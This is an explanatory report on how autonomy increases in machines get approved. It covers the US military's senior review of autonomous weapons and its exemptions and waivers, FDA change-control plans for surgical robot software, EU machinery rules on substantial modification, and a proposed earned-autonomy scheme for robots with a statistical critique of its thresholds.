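All the signatories work for the department that wants the weapon. They are still more independent than a programme manager who approves the weapon he is developing, because they have different duties and each can refuse approval. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials advises them. Its members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so a contractor's staff cannot sit on it. Boeing's employees, by contrast, could approve parts of the 737 MAX.

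### Exemptions and the waiver

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it against urgent or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
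- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so none applies to a weapon that selects people as targets by itself. But equipment can have people inside, as a crewed aircraft does. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews.

Whoever classifies a weapon as exempt must record the reasons before development and again before fielding. This improves on the NRC's rule for nuclear plants, which requires no written record when an operator screens out a change. But the military service that wants the weapon can make the classification itself, and the working group advises on it only when asked.

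In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. If the Deputy Secretary agreed, an official who supports a weapon could therefore use a waiver to bypass colleagues who would refuse to sign. Testing and legal review are separate requirements and still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence policy act for 2026 also requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

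### One drone through the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. The table applies the chart to a hypothetical attack drone whose body, camera and warhead stay the same while its software and use change.

| Version of the drone | Category | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a tank on a screen, and the drone follows and hits it | Semi-autonomous | No |
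| The operator picks a column of tanks, and the drone chooses which one to hit | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone searches an area for any tank of a given model and attacks unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| The drone does the same with no way for the operator to stop it | Autonomous | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it |
| The drone defends an occupied base against a mass drone attack, and the operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
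| After approval for tanks in open desert, new software lets it attack trucks in towns | Autonomous | Yes, if the change is substantial |

The software update that lets the drone search for its own targets needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Under a material-change test, later modifications need new approval if the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This test is broader than California's list for robotaxis because it includes algorithms, but "substantially" is as open to argument as the NRC's "more than minimal".

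The boundary between choosing targets within a group and searching for targets can also shift during a mission. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may look for them one by one. If the tanks drove at 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The drones would have to decide which tanks in that area had belonged to the formation, a decision the operator appeared to have made before launch.

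A drone may also change category without new software. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a mission under an operator's supervision. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to attack, according to Just Security. A drone used only with this restriction is in effect semi-autonomous. Removing the restriction might require only a changed setting and a new instruction to the crew.

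The Department of Defense prohibits commanders from making such a change without specific approval. Enforcing this requires a way to find out afterwards who selected each target. In 2021 a United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would require weapons to keep records of their target selection.

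### New tests when the operating state changes

The directive also requires new tests when software changes the states a weapon can be in or how it moves between them. The hypothetical drone's states might be searching, waiting for the operator and attacking. The semi-autonomous version must wait for the operator before it attacks. The update lets it go straight from searching to attacking. This adds no state but changes the table of permitted moves between states, which the Department of Defense calls the state transition matrix.

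Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require the department to test the whole weapon again. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides which tests to order. The Congressional Research Service notes that machine learning could cause a change that requires retesting.

Some dangerous changes do not alter the matrix. If engineers retrain the drone's image recognition, the drone may keep the same three states but start to mistake farm machinery for tanks. The directive covers this with a broader requirement to test further changes to ensure that they do not degrade critical safety features.

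Testers would need many trials to find a modest error rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 attacks without a wrong target would show with 95% confidence that the drone hits a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. The department encourages simulation and can run many of these trials that way. But an enemy who learns what confuses the drone will try to make it fail more often, so even a good record in last year's fighting may be weak evidence of how it will perform this year. The directive therefore requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

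This work needs staff and money. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The same Senate bill would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work reliably under realistic conditions.

### How much the public knows about the review

Public evidence doesn't show how often officials have used the senior review, or whether they have rejected any weapon. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress's defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

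When asked in June 2026 about a larger role for AI in targeting, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The statement covers only AI, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. A weapon that homes in on radar signals by a fixed rule could also select its own targets.

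The FAA's records of engine shutdowns and the NTSB's accident reports let outsiders check some decisions about aircraft and cars. The Senate bill would create an equivalent for weapons, an incident repository that tracks failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write the senior review into law, making the review harder for a defence secretary to abolish. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered the bill's prospects in the full Congress uncertain.

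### The audit of October 2026

A Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Pentagon's wider use of AI gives some indication of how well its departments follow their own guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed the department's approach to "Responsible AI", a set of principles and practices for using AI safely and lawfully. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one selected use, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

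According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. This is not necessarily bad, since finding risks is a normal part of careful development. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

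The answers about monitoring are the most relevant to the senior review, which requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service. But GAO also asked about projects that weren't weapons, and some projects were so early that their teams may not yet have planned for deployment. Ten projects are also too few to say much about the 378. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

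The Pentagon office in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished. A council meant to help solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

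The shortage matters for weapons because the senior officials must check that an AI-equipped weapon is consistent with this plan. If few people can explain how to apply it, the officials may have little to rely on beyond the programme's own account. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October, GAO told the reporter of the KJZZ article.

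The chief AI officer has also lost some independence. According to GAO, this official reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 but now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That under secretary also signs the approvals for formal development, so a warning from the AI office may have to pass through an official whose job is to advance new technology.

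### The April doctrine and the June order

The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV, the new text states that a person initiates actions in current practice, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change resembles the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but that reliance on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

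The doctrine may influence the senior review even though it does not approve any particular weapon. Officials judge a weapon partly by how commanders intend to use it, so if commanders come to expect machines to initiate attacks, a design that waits for a person may look too slow.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Just Security reports a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a revision by early December. It could have revised the directive without publishing the new version, but a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain why.

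A revision could keep the senior review but weaken it by moving weapons out of its scope. For example, a looser definition of a specific target group could let a drone that searches for scattered tanks count as semi-autonomous. The three officials would then review fewer weapons. Just Security argued instead for keeping the categories but defining more tightly how specific a group must be.

The department has also tried to stop AI suppliers from setting their own limits. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". A supplier's refusal is an outside check on the department,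 but a company has no public mandate to decide how a country defends itself. If the department removes that check, its internal review becomes more important.

### Counter-drone weapons: delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum changing how the department approves defences against hostile drones. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's work against small drones. If an approving office does not answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify the defence secretary's office.

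A corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo also tells approving offices to do the following:

- issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk;
- use another service's or agency's earlier approvals and test results where they are relevant;
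- complete legal reviews of weapons within about ten days of receiving the necessary information;
- avoid repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Delay can be dangerous here, as it can when robotaxis would replace worse drivers. Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack every 200 days, and a new defence would stop half of them. A 30-day review would then cost:

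30/200 × ½ = 0.075 attacks

If the review has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would cause as much harm as two attacks, its expected benefit is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 attacks, so it is worth the wait. A 60-day review with the same benefit would not be worth it, because the delay would do as much harm as 0.15 attacks. An official who counts only the accidents a review prevents, and not the harm from delay, will make the review too long.

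Requiring a signed reason for each refusal counters an official's incentive to refuse too often, but it may lead officials to approve too often. An official with doubts about a jammer can approve it, or refuse and explain the decision to a task force whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use. ExecutiveGov describes no similar duty to explain an approval. A more balanced rule would require a short signed reason for either decision and a later comparison of both with what happened.

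The task force also coordinates the safety reviews, so it helps both assess and promote the systems. This may reduce duplication, and a service that has already tested a system need not repeat the work. But if the first review missed a fault, others may rely on its flawed findings. A jammer that worked safely at a desert base could disrupt aircraft at a base beside a civilian airport. That could be classified as a new use or as the same use in a new place, depending on who classifies it.

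Many of these defences, such as jammers and operator-supervised guns that protect an occupied base, would also be exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are among the main checks on such systems before use. A gun that selects and shoots down drones that are only filming the base might not be exempt, because it would not be intercepting an attack.

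The memo does not change the existing rules on operational use or authorise violations of the law, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Bases can therefore receive weapons sooner, but their commanders gain no new right to fire them. Authorisers of other machines can also approve equipment faster while keeping strict limits on where and how people use it.

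### A command that would buy and fight

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would have "service-like authorities" and combine procurement with operations, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. This could let engineers learn quickly from the troops who use their machines. In the terms used for companies such as Uber, the command would be the operator and would also take on much of the developer's role.

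A later memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that the command needs a law from Congress. If Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

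Combining development and operations makes a separate authoriser more important, because the people who want a weapon quickly would also control much of the evidence about it. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, defence agencies and Special Operations Command to submit autonomous weapons for senior review, but the new command did not exist when the Department of Defense wrote that list. A revised directive could add the command or have another service submit its weapons. If it let the command approve its own weapons, it would remove most of the separation that the senior review provides.

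### The case for a ban and the case for the directive

Human Rights Watch has long campaigned for a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their concerns include who would be accountable for an unlawful attack, and whether a machine can, as the law of war requires, distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

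These critics think even a better senior review would not be enough. Three officials can check months beforehand that a drone usually recognises a tank, but they cannot know whether a school bus will be next to the tank when the drone attacks. "Appropriate" human judgement also has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to show that a weapon allows too little of it.

Defenders of the directive think its flexibility is necessary. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every weapon and situation. An interceptor that has seconds to stop a missile needs different rules from a drone that searches for hours. In another paper that year, the government argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may be true of some weapons, but officials would need test results for each weapon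 and setting, because good results from an interceptor don't show that a drone can attack tanks accurately or safely.

Defenders also reply that the officials do not have to judge each attack, because commanders must still follow the law of war when they use an approved weapon. The disagreement is then partly about how long a commander's judgement remains valid after launch. Little is likely to change if a drone attacks within a minute in an empty stretch of desert, but if it searches a town for an hour, civilians may move into the area after the commander has judged an attack lawful. The directive addresses this by requiring weapons to stay within the commander's intended time and area, but it sets no maximum for either.

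## Surgical and factory robots changed after approval

Hospitals and factories, like armies, own machines that can gain autonomy through a software update years after purchase. In the United States, the maker of a surgical robot can get approval for some updates before developing them. Under European machinery law, a factory that alters its own robot can become legally responsible as its manufacturer, depending on how much danger the change adds. Both sets of rules cover changes to the machine, so an employer who gives an unchanged robot new work may not need anyone else's approval.

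### How much autonomy surgical robots have

Most surgical robots have little autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 and rated each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Number of robots |
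|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Acts with more independence, up to full autonomy | 0 |

The da Vinci robot is at level 1 because the surgeon controls its every movement. The TSolution One, at level 3, plans a knee or hip operation and mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Of the other two level 3 robots, one takes prostate biopsies and the other extracts hair follicles for transplants.

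The ratings depend on the scale. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling at level 4 on a different scale, because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan.

The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 19 of the robots came with clinical testing data, although these included all three at level 3. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between successive devices add up to a large one. Software updates could have the same effect on a single robot.

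### Approving an update in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

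- the description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve;
- the modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and install it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand;
- the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that the plan list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and these changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a retrained model fails its test for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the model. A manufacturer that departs from the protocol will probably need a new submission, even for a change that the plan lists. The FDA can take legal action against a company that ignores these limits, including seizing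 its devices.

The FDA agrees to the particular change and the test in advance, whereas a nuclear operator judges its own changes against general criteria. But the manufacturer runs the test and decides whether the new software has passed. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, even when the company next applies for something else. It therefore relies on the manufacturer's records and its own enforcement power.

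### The plan for Moon Surgical's robot

The French company Moon Surgical makes a robot called Maestro, whose two motorised arms hold instruments during keyhole surgery. The surgeon moves an instrument by hand, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go. A function called ScoPilot recognises instruments in the video image and, on the surgeon's command, moves the camera to follow one.

On 27 June 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows two changes to ScoPilot. Moon may retrain the software to recognise the existing types of instrument more accurately and across more brands. Moon may also train it to recognise cautery hooks, which surgeons use to cut tissue and stop bleeding. A Moon employee installs each new version, and users receive a release note and a new manual.

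Jeff Alvarez, Moon's chief strategy officer, said the plan would let the company "continuously expand what ScoPilot can do", according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*. The two changes it allows are much narrower. Moon may train the software to follow a cautery hook with the robot's camera, but the plan does not let the robot cut with one. In its public summary, Moon promises tests equivalent to those for the existing instruments but gives no pass marks, so a hospital cannot tell from the summary how often the software may be wrong.

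The FDA's 2025 records for the da Vinci SP and Versius Plus and its 2026 record for the AquaBeam show that these surgical robots were cleared without such a plan. The FDA took between 154 and 267 days to decide on these three applications, and 88 days on Moon's. The applications covered different changes, so the times don't allow a fair comparison between companies, but they show how much waiting a plan could save a manufacturer that updates its software several times a year.

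### Better tissue recognition and autonomous suturing

Suppose a robot like Maestro also outlines blood vessels on the surgeon's screen. The original software finds 95% of the vessels but sometimes outlines tissue that isn't a vessel. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to reduce these false outlines, as long as the software still finds more than 93% of the vessels. This resembles the FDA's example of a patient monitor whose maker wants it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

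The test needs enough cases to detect a loss of two percentage points. If the new software still finds 95% of vessels, the number of independent cases *n* must satisfy:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*) ≤ 0.02

This gives about 460 cases. With only 100, the margin of error would exceed four points, and the manufacturer could not show that the software was still good enough.

If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a two-point loss each time, ten updates could reduce the share of vessels found from 95% to 75%. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one before it, which should prevent this. California's DMV similarly measures a robotaxi's speed increases from the approved speed.

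A manufacturer could also keep retraining until a version passes by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Recording every failure lets an inspector see how many attempts came before the success. The FDA also wants manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data.

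The table shows how the rules would apply to several updates of this robot.

| Update | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retrained software makes fewer false outlines and passes every test in the plan | No |
| The same software passes, but the manufacturer judged the results by a different reference standard from the one it had promised | Yes |
| The software works with a thermal camera that the plan does not mention | Yes |
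| The robot stitches tissue by itself | Yes |

The plan could not include suturing, because stitching tissue would be a new intended use for a robot that the FDA cleared to hold instruments and outline vessels. The manufacturer would need to show that the robot can place a stitch safely and cope with a torn thread or unexpected bleeding. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, reports that experimental robots have already joined sections of intestine under supervision in controlled conditions. That is still far from managing a whole operation. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA may require future robots at levels 4 and 5 to go through premarket approval, its most demanding route, which could make them safer but also keep small companies out.

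Some updates are harder to classify because retraining can produce an unplanned ability. In another FDA example, a retrained patient monitor can predict that a patient will become unstable, while the earlier version could only detect instability after it began. The manufacturer must file a new submission before advertising this ability because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

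An update within the plan can also reduce supervision without changing the robot's official autonomy level. If the vessel outlines become more reliable, a surgeon may check them less carefully, as Uber's test driver stopped watching a car that seldom made mistakes. The manufacturer could test for this by running trials with surgeons as well as with recorded images.

The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself automatically or adapt to each hospital. Local versions may suit their patients better, but there is less evidence about each one. If 100 hospitals each perform 50 operations a month with the same version, a month without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 5,000. If every hospital has its own version, the bound for each version rises to 3 in 50. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what automatic updates can change.

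### Substantial modification under European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers factory arms, warehouse vehicles and many service robots. It applies from January 2027. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that the regulation takes effect directly in every member state, unlike the directive it replaces.

The regulation covers changes to machines already on the market or in use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already included changes "by physical or digital means" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*), so a software update can count. Under the final text, a change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The new or increased danger must also require either new protective devices that involve altering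 the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine, or for the affected part of a production line. They must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, carry out the required conformity assessment and declare that the machine meets the rules. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt.

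| Change to a factory robot | Substantial modification? | Who is responsible for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs an update that it planned and covered in its original risk assessment | No | The manufacturer |
| The factory installs another company's software to make the arm move faster, and must connect a new light barrier to the safety controls | Yes | The factory, as manufacturer |
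| The factory installs software that lets the arm choose which part to pick up, without adding any danger | No | The factory, as employer |
| The factory uses the unchanged robot for a different task | Probably not | The factory, as employer |

In the third case, the robot's autonomy rises but the change is not substantial. The definition depends on danger and the protection it requires, so it excludes harmless increases in autonomy. But the factory has to judge the danger first, and if it wrongly decides that the existing fence is enough, it may also conclude that it has made no substantial modification. Even when it accepts the manufacturer's duties, it may lack the original design documents and test results needed to carry them out.

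The manufacturer has more freedom because it can plan an update in advance. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that for most machinery no outside body has to review the manufacturer's assessment. However, if a machine's control system changes its own behaviour, the regulation requires the manufacturer to design it so that the machine stays within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets these limits itself, so defining them broadly leaves the robot more freedom.

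### Safety functions that keep learning

The regulation as adopted in 2023 requires an outside body to assess six higher-risk categories of machinery before sale, according to a European Parliament summary. One category covers safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The regulation treats such systems similarly when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

A safety function is one whose failure would put people at greater risk. If a warehouse robot uses a camera and a learning system to recognise people and stop before hitting them, that system needs the outside assessment. If the robot uses machine learning only to choose how to grip a box, and a fixed laser scanner stops it near people, the learning system does not perform a safety function.

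This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning software separate from the system that stops the robot. Separating them is often good engineering, because the scanner still works when the learning software makes a mistake. But it protects people less well from dangers the scanner was not designed for, such as a robot dropping a heavy box from a high shelf. It is also unclear whether the wording covers software that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes, since its behaviour no longer evolves in use.

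### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed which law governs AI in machinery. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Before the change, manufacturers faced having to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

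The amendment exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, manufacturers therefore do not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under that act. The European Commission must instead write health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, describes the amendment as late and long contentious.

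One set of rules should be easier to follow than two, and machinery specialists may write better requirements for a robot arm than those in a general AI law. But a company that designs a robot before the Commission finishes the requirements has to guess at some of them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May, when the deal was still provisional, that manufacturers must assess risks using current technical standards until the official European ones appear. It added that they should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

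### New work for an unchanged robot

An employer can widen a robot's operating envelope without changing its hardware or software. Suppose a mobile robot works 2,000 hours a year on the night shift, when it meets one person an hour. If one meeting in 100,000 ends in an injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.02 a year. If the employer moves the robot to the day shift, where it meets 50 people an hour, the expected number rises to one a year.

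The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, deals with part of this problem. Its 2025 edition has separate parts for the robot's manufacturer and for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with grippers, conveyors and guards to do a particular job. The integrator must assess the risks of the whole installation, including its tasks and the people nearby, check that the protective measures work, and give the user instructions that include the limits of safe use.

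The standard places few direct requirements on the employer using the robot. The employer needs to tell the integrator what the robot will do, and later keep to the limits in the instructions. If the employer changes the task, the integrator's assessment may no longer apply, but the standard does not create an authority that must approve the change. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

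The employer therefore usually approves the change. European workplace law requires employers to assess risks, provide equipment that suits the work and consult workers about new technology. Labour inspectors can intervene, but they do not normally approve each new task beforehand. The employer then operates the robot, authorises the change and often assesses it too, while its workers bear most of the risk of injury.

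Hospitals have a similar freedom. Lee and colleagues note that regulating the practice of medicine is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA. If a hospital asked one surgeon to supervise two bone-milling robots at once, each robot would get less supervision, even though its software hadn't changed.

An integrator could make such changes harder to overlook by locking the robot's speed, area and permitted tasks, so that the employer has to ask before loosening those limits. The employer would then have to explain the new task to someone outside the production team, although the integrator would still be a supplier that wants to keep a customer.

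## Proposals for robots that earn more autonomy

An employer can usually give an unchanged robot new work without anyone else's approval. A proposal called Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA) would require a separate authorisation for each job and place, and would let a robot work with less supervision only after it had done well under closer supervision. Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States, proposed LEA as the last stage of a three-layer scheme. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offered the scheme for testing and invited comments on LEA until 30 November 2026. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

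### One robot, one task and one site

An LEA grant permits one identified robot to do one class of task at one site. The same robot could hold one grant to move boxes in a warehouse by itself and another to deliver meals in a care home under supervision.

The levels start at A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, followed by assisted execution (A1) and supervised autonomy on a task (A2). At A3, conditional autonomy, the robot may work for long periods without anyone watching. A4 is limited high autonomy. A5 would remove all supervision and limits, but no robot can qualify for it because Eide and Holt think the available evidence cannot support granting it.

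Two features of the job cap the level, however well the robot performs.

| Feature | Class | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact | No contact, or working near people and talking to them | No cap from contact |
| Human contact | Physical help | A2, with live supervision |
| Human contact | Clinical actions | A1 |
| Learning | Fixed software, or updates only after tests | A4 |
| Learning | Learns on site | A3 |
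| Learning | Learns from the whole fleet | A2, unless each site controls its own updates |

The setting limits which experience counts towards a grant of autonomy, but not the level a robot can be granted. Experience in a factory does not count towards a grant in a care home, and experience in a care home does not count towards one in a private house. The robot must also complete its supervised hours at the site where it will work, so it would have to start again even if it moved between two similar care homes.

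This would close much of the gap in today's workplace rules, but some expansions could still happen without a new grant. A warehouse robot that moves from the night shift to the day shift does the same task at the same site, so it might not need one even if it meets 50 times as many people. A grant also records how the software may change, but not which version the robot runs. The same physical robot can operate at a different autonomy level with a different control system, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *the two axes of robot classification* points out. Eide and Holt require tests before each update, but give no rule for how many earlier hours still count after it.

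### Testing the AI model and the whole robot

Before anyone applies for a grant, the AI model that runs the robot must pass a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. An independent body then examines the complete robot. Eide and Holt justify these additional checks partly with results from ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier benchmark that Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built at Google DeepMind (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025).

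One part of the benchmark tests whether a model respects the physical limits of a particular robot. The instructions might state that each arm can carry 10 kg and that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg. The model is then given a picture and must point to the objects the robot can handle. Pointing to even one object that exceeds the limits counts as a violation. Over 164 problems, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The models were much better at recognising danger described in text, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. The smaller, faster models that could run on board a robot generally scored lower.

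These rates do not predict how often a working robot would make a mistake. Jindal and colleagues used AI to generate the pictures and kept only those in which human raters agreed that at least one object broke the limits, so every problem contained an object that could cause a mistake. The tests also did not involve a moving robot. The results are weak evidence about Eide and Holt's example, in which a care home resident asks a robot for insulin and the robot should refuse and call a nurse, because a model that fails to recognize that a box is too heavy could still follow a rule against giving out medicine.

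The models are also a year older than the scheme. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released new robot models and a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls one of the new models the company's safest yet at following safety constraints. The company made this assessment itself, using tests it helped design.

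Eide and Holt suggest that a robot should start work near residents only if its model violates constraints in fewer than 15% of the relevant ASIMOV-Agentic scenarios. A model just under that limit would still fail about one scenario in seven, so the limit makes sense only as a first screen.

The second layer, called CRAB, scores the whole robot on eight abilities, such as planning, correcting its own errors and recognising when it should not act. In the preprint's worked example, a meal-delivery robot scores 920 for respecting limits but only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750. The weighted average of 857 would hide that weakness, so the decision is based on the separate scores. The robot gets a conditional result and starts at A2. Wybe Labs has not yet fully specified how examiners would build or score the test scenarios, so it is too early to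 say how reliable the scores would be.

### How much 400 hours can prove

The meal-delivery robot may move from A2 to A3 if it meets four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours of the task at the site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that the robot's behaviour made necessary;
- the correct fallback procedure in at least 98% of the cases that call for it;
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse.

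The second condition allows one intervention over 400 hours. Even a robot that needed none in that time would not have shown that it meets the limit. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its intervention rate would be 3/400, or 0.75 per 100 hours, which is three times the limit. Lowering the bound to 0.25 per 100 hours would take about 1,200 hours with no interventions, or about 1,900 hours with one.

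The test can also be judged by which robots would pass it. If interventions happen independently at a steady rate, a robot that needs an average of *m* interventions per 400 hours has a probability of (1 + *m*)e⁻ᵐ of needing no more than one in that time.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Average number in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 (the limit) | 1 | 74% |
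| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows would pass about two times in five. If the operator could begin a new 400-hour period after each failed attempt, a robot at three times the limit would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The test does keep out most robots that are much worse than the limit. Eide and Holt call their figures informed proposals, not validated ones, and hope to calibrate them with data from a Nordic research programme on robots in elderly care that runs until 2029.

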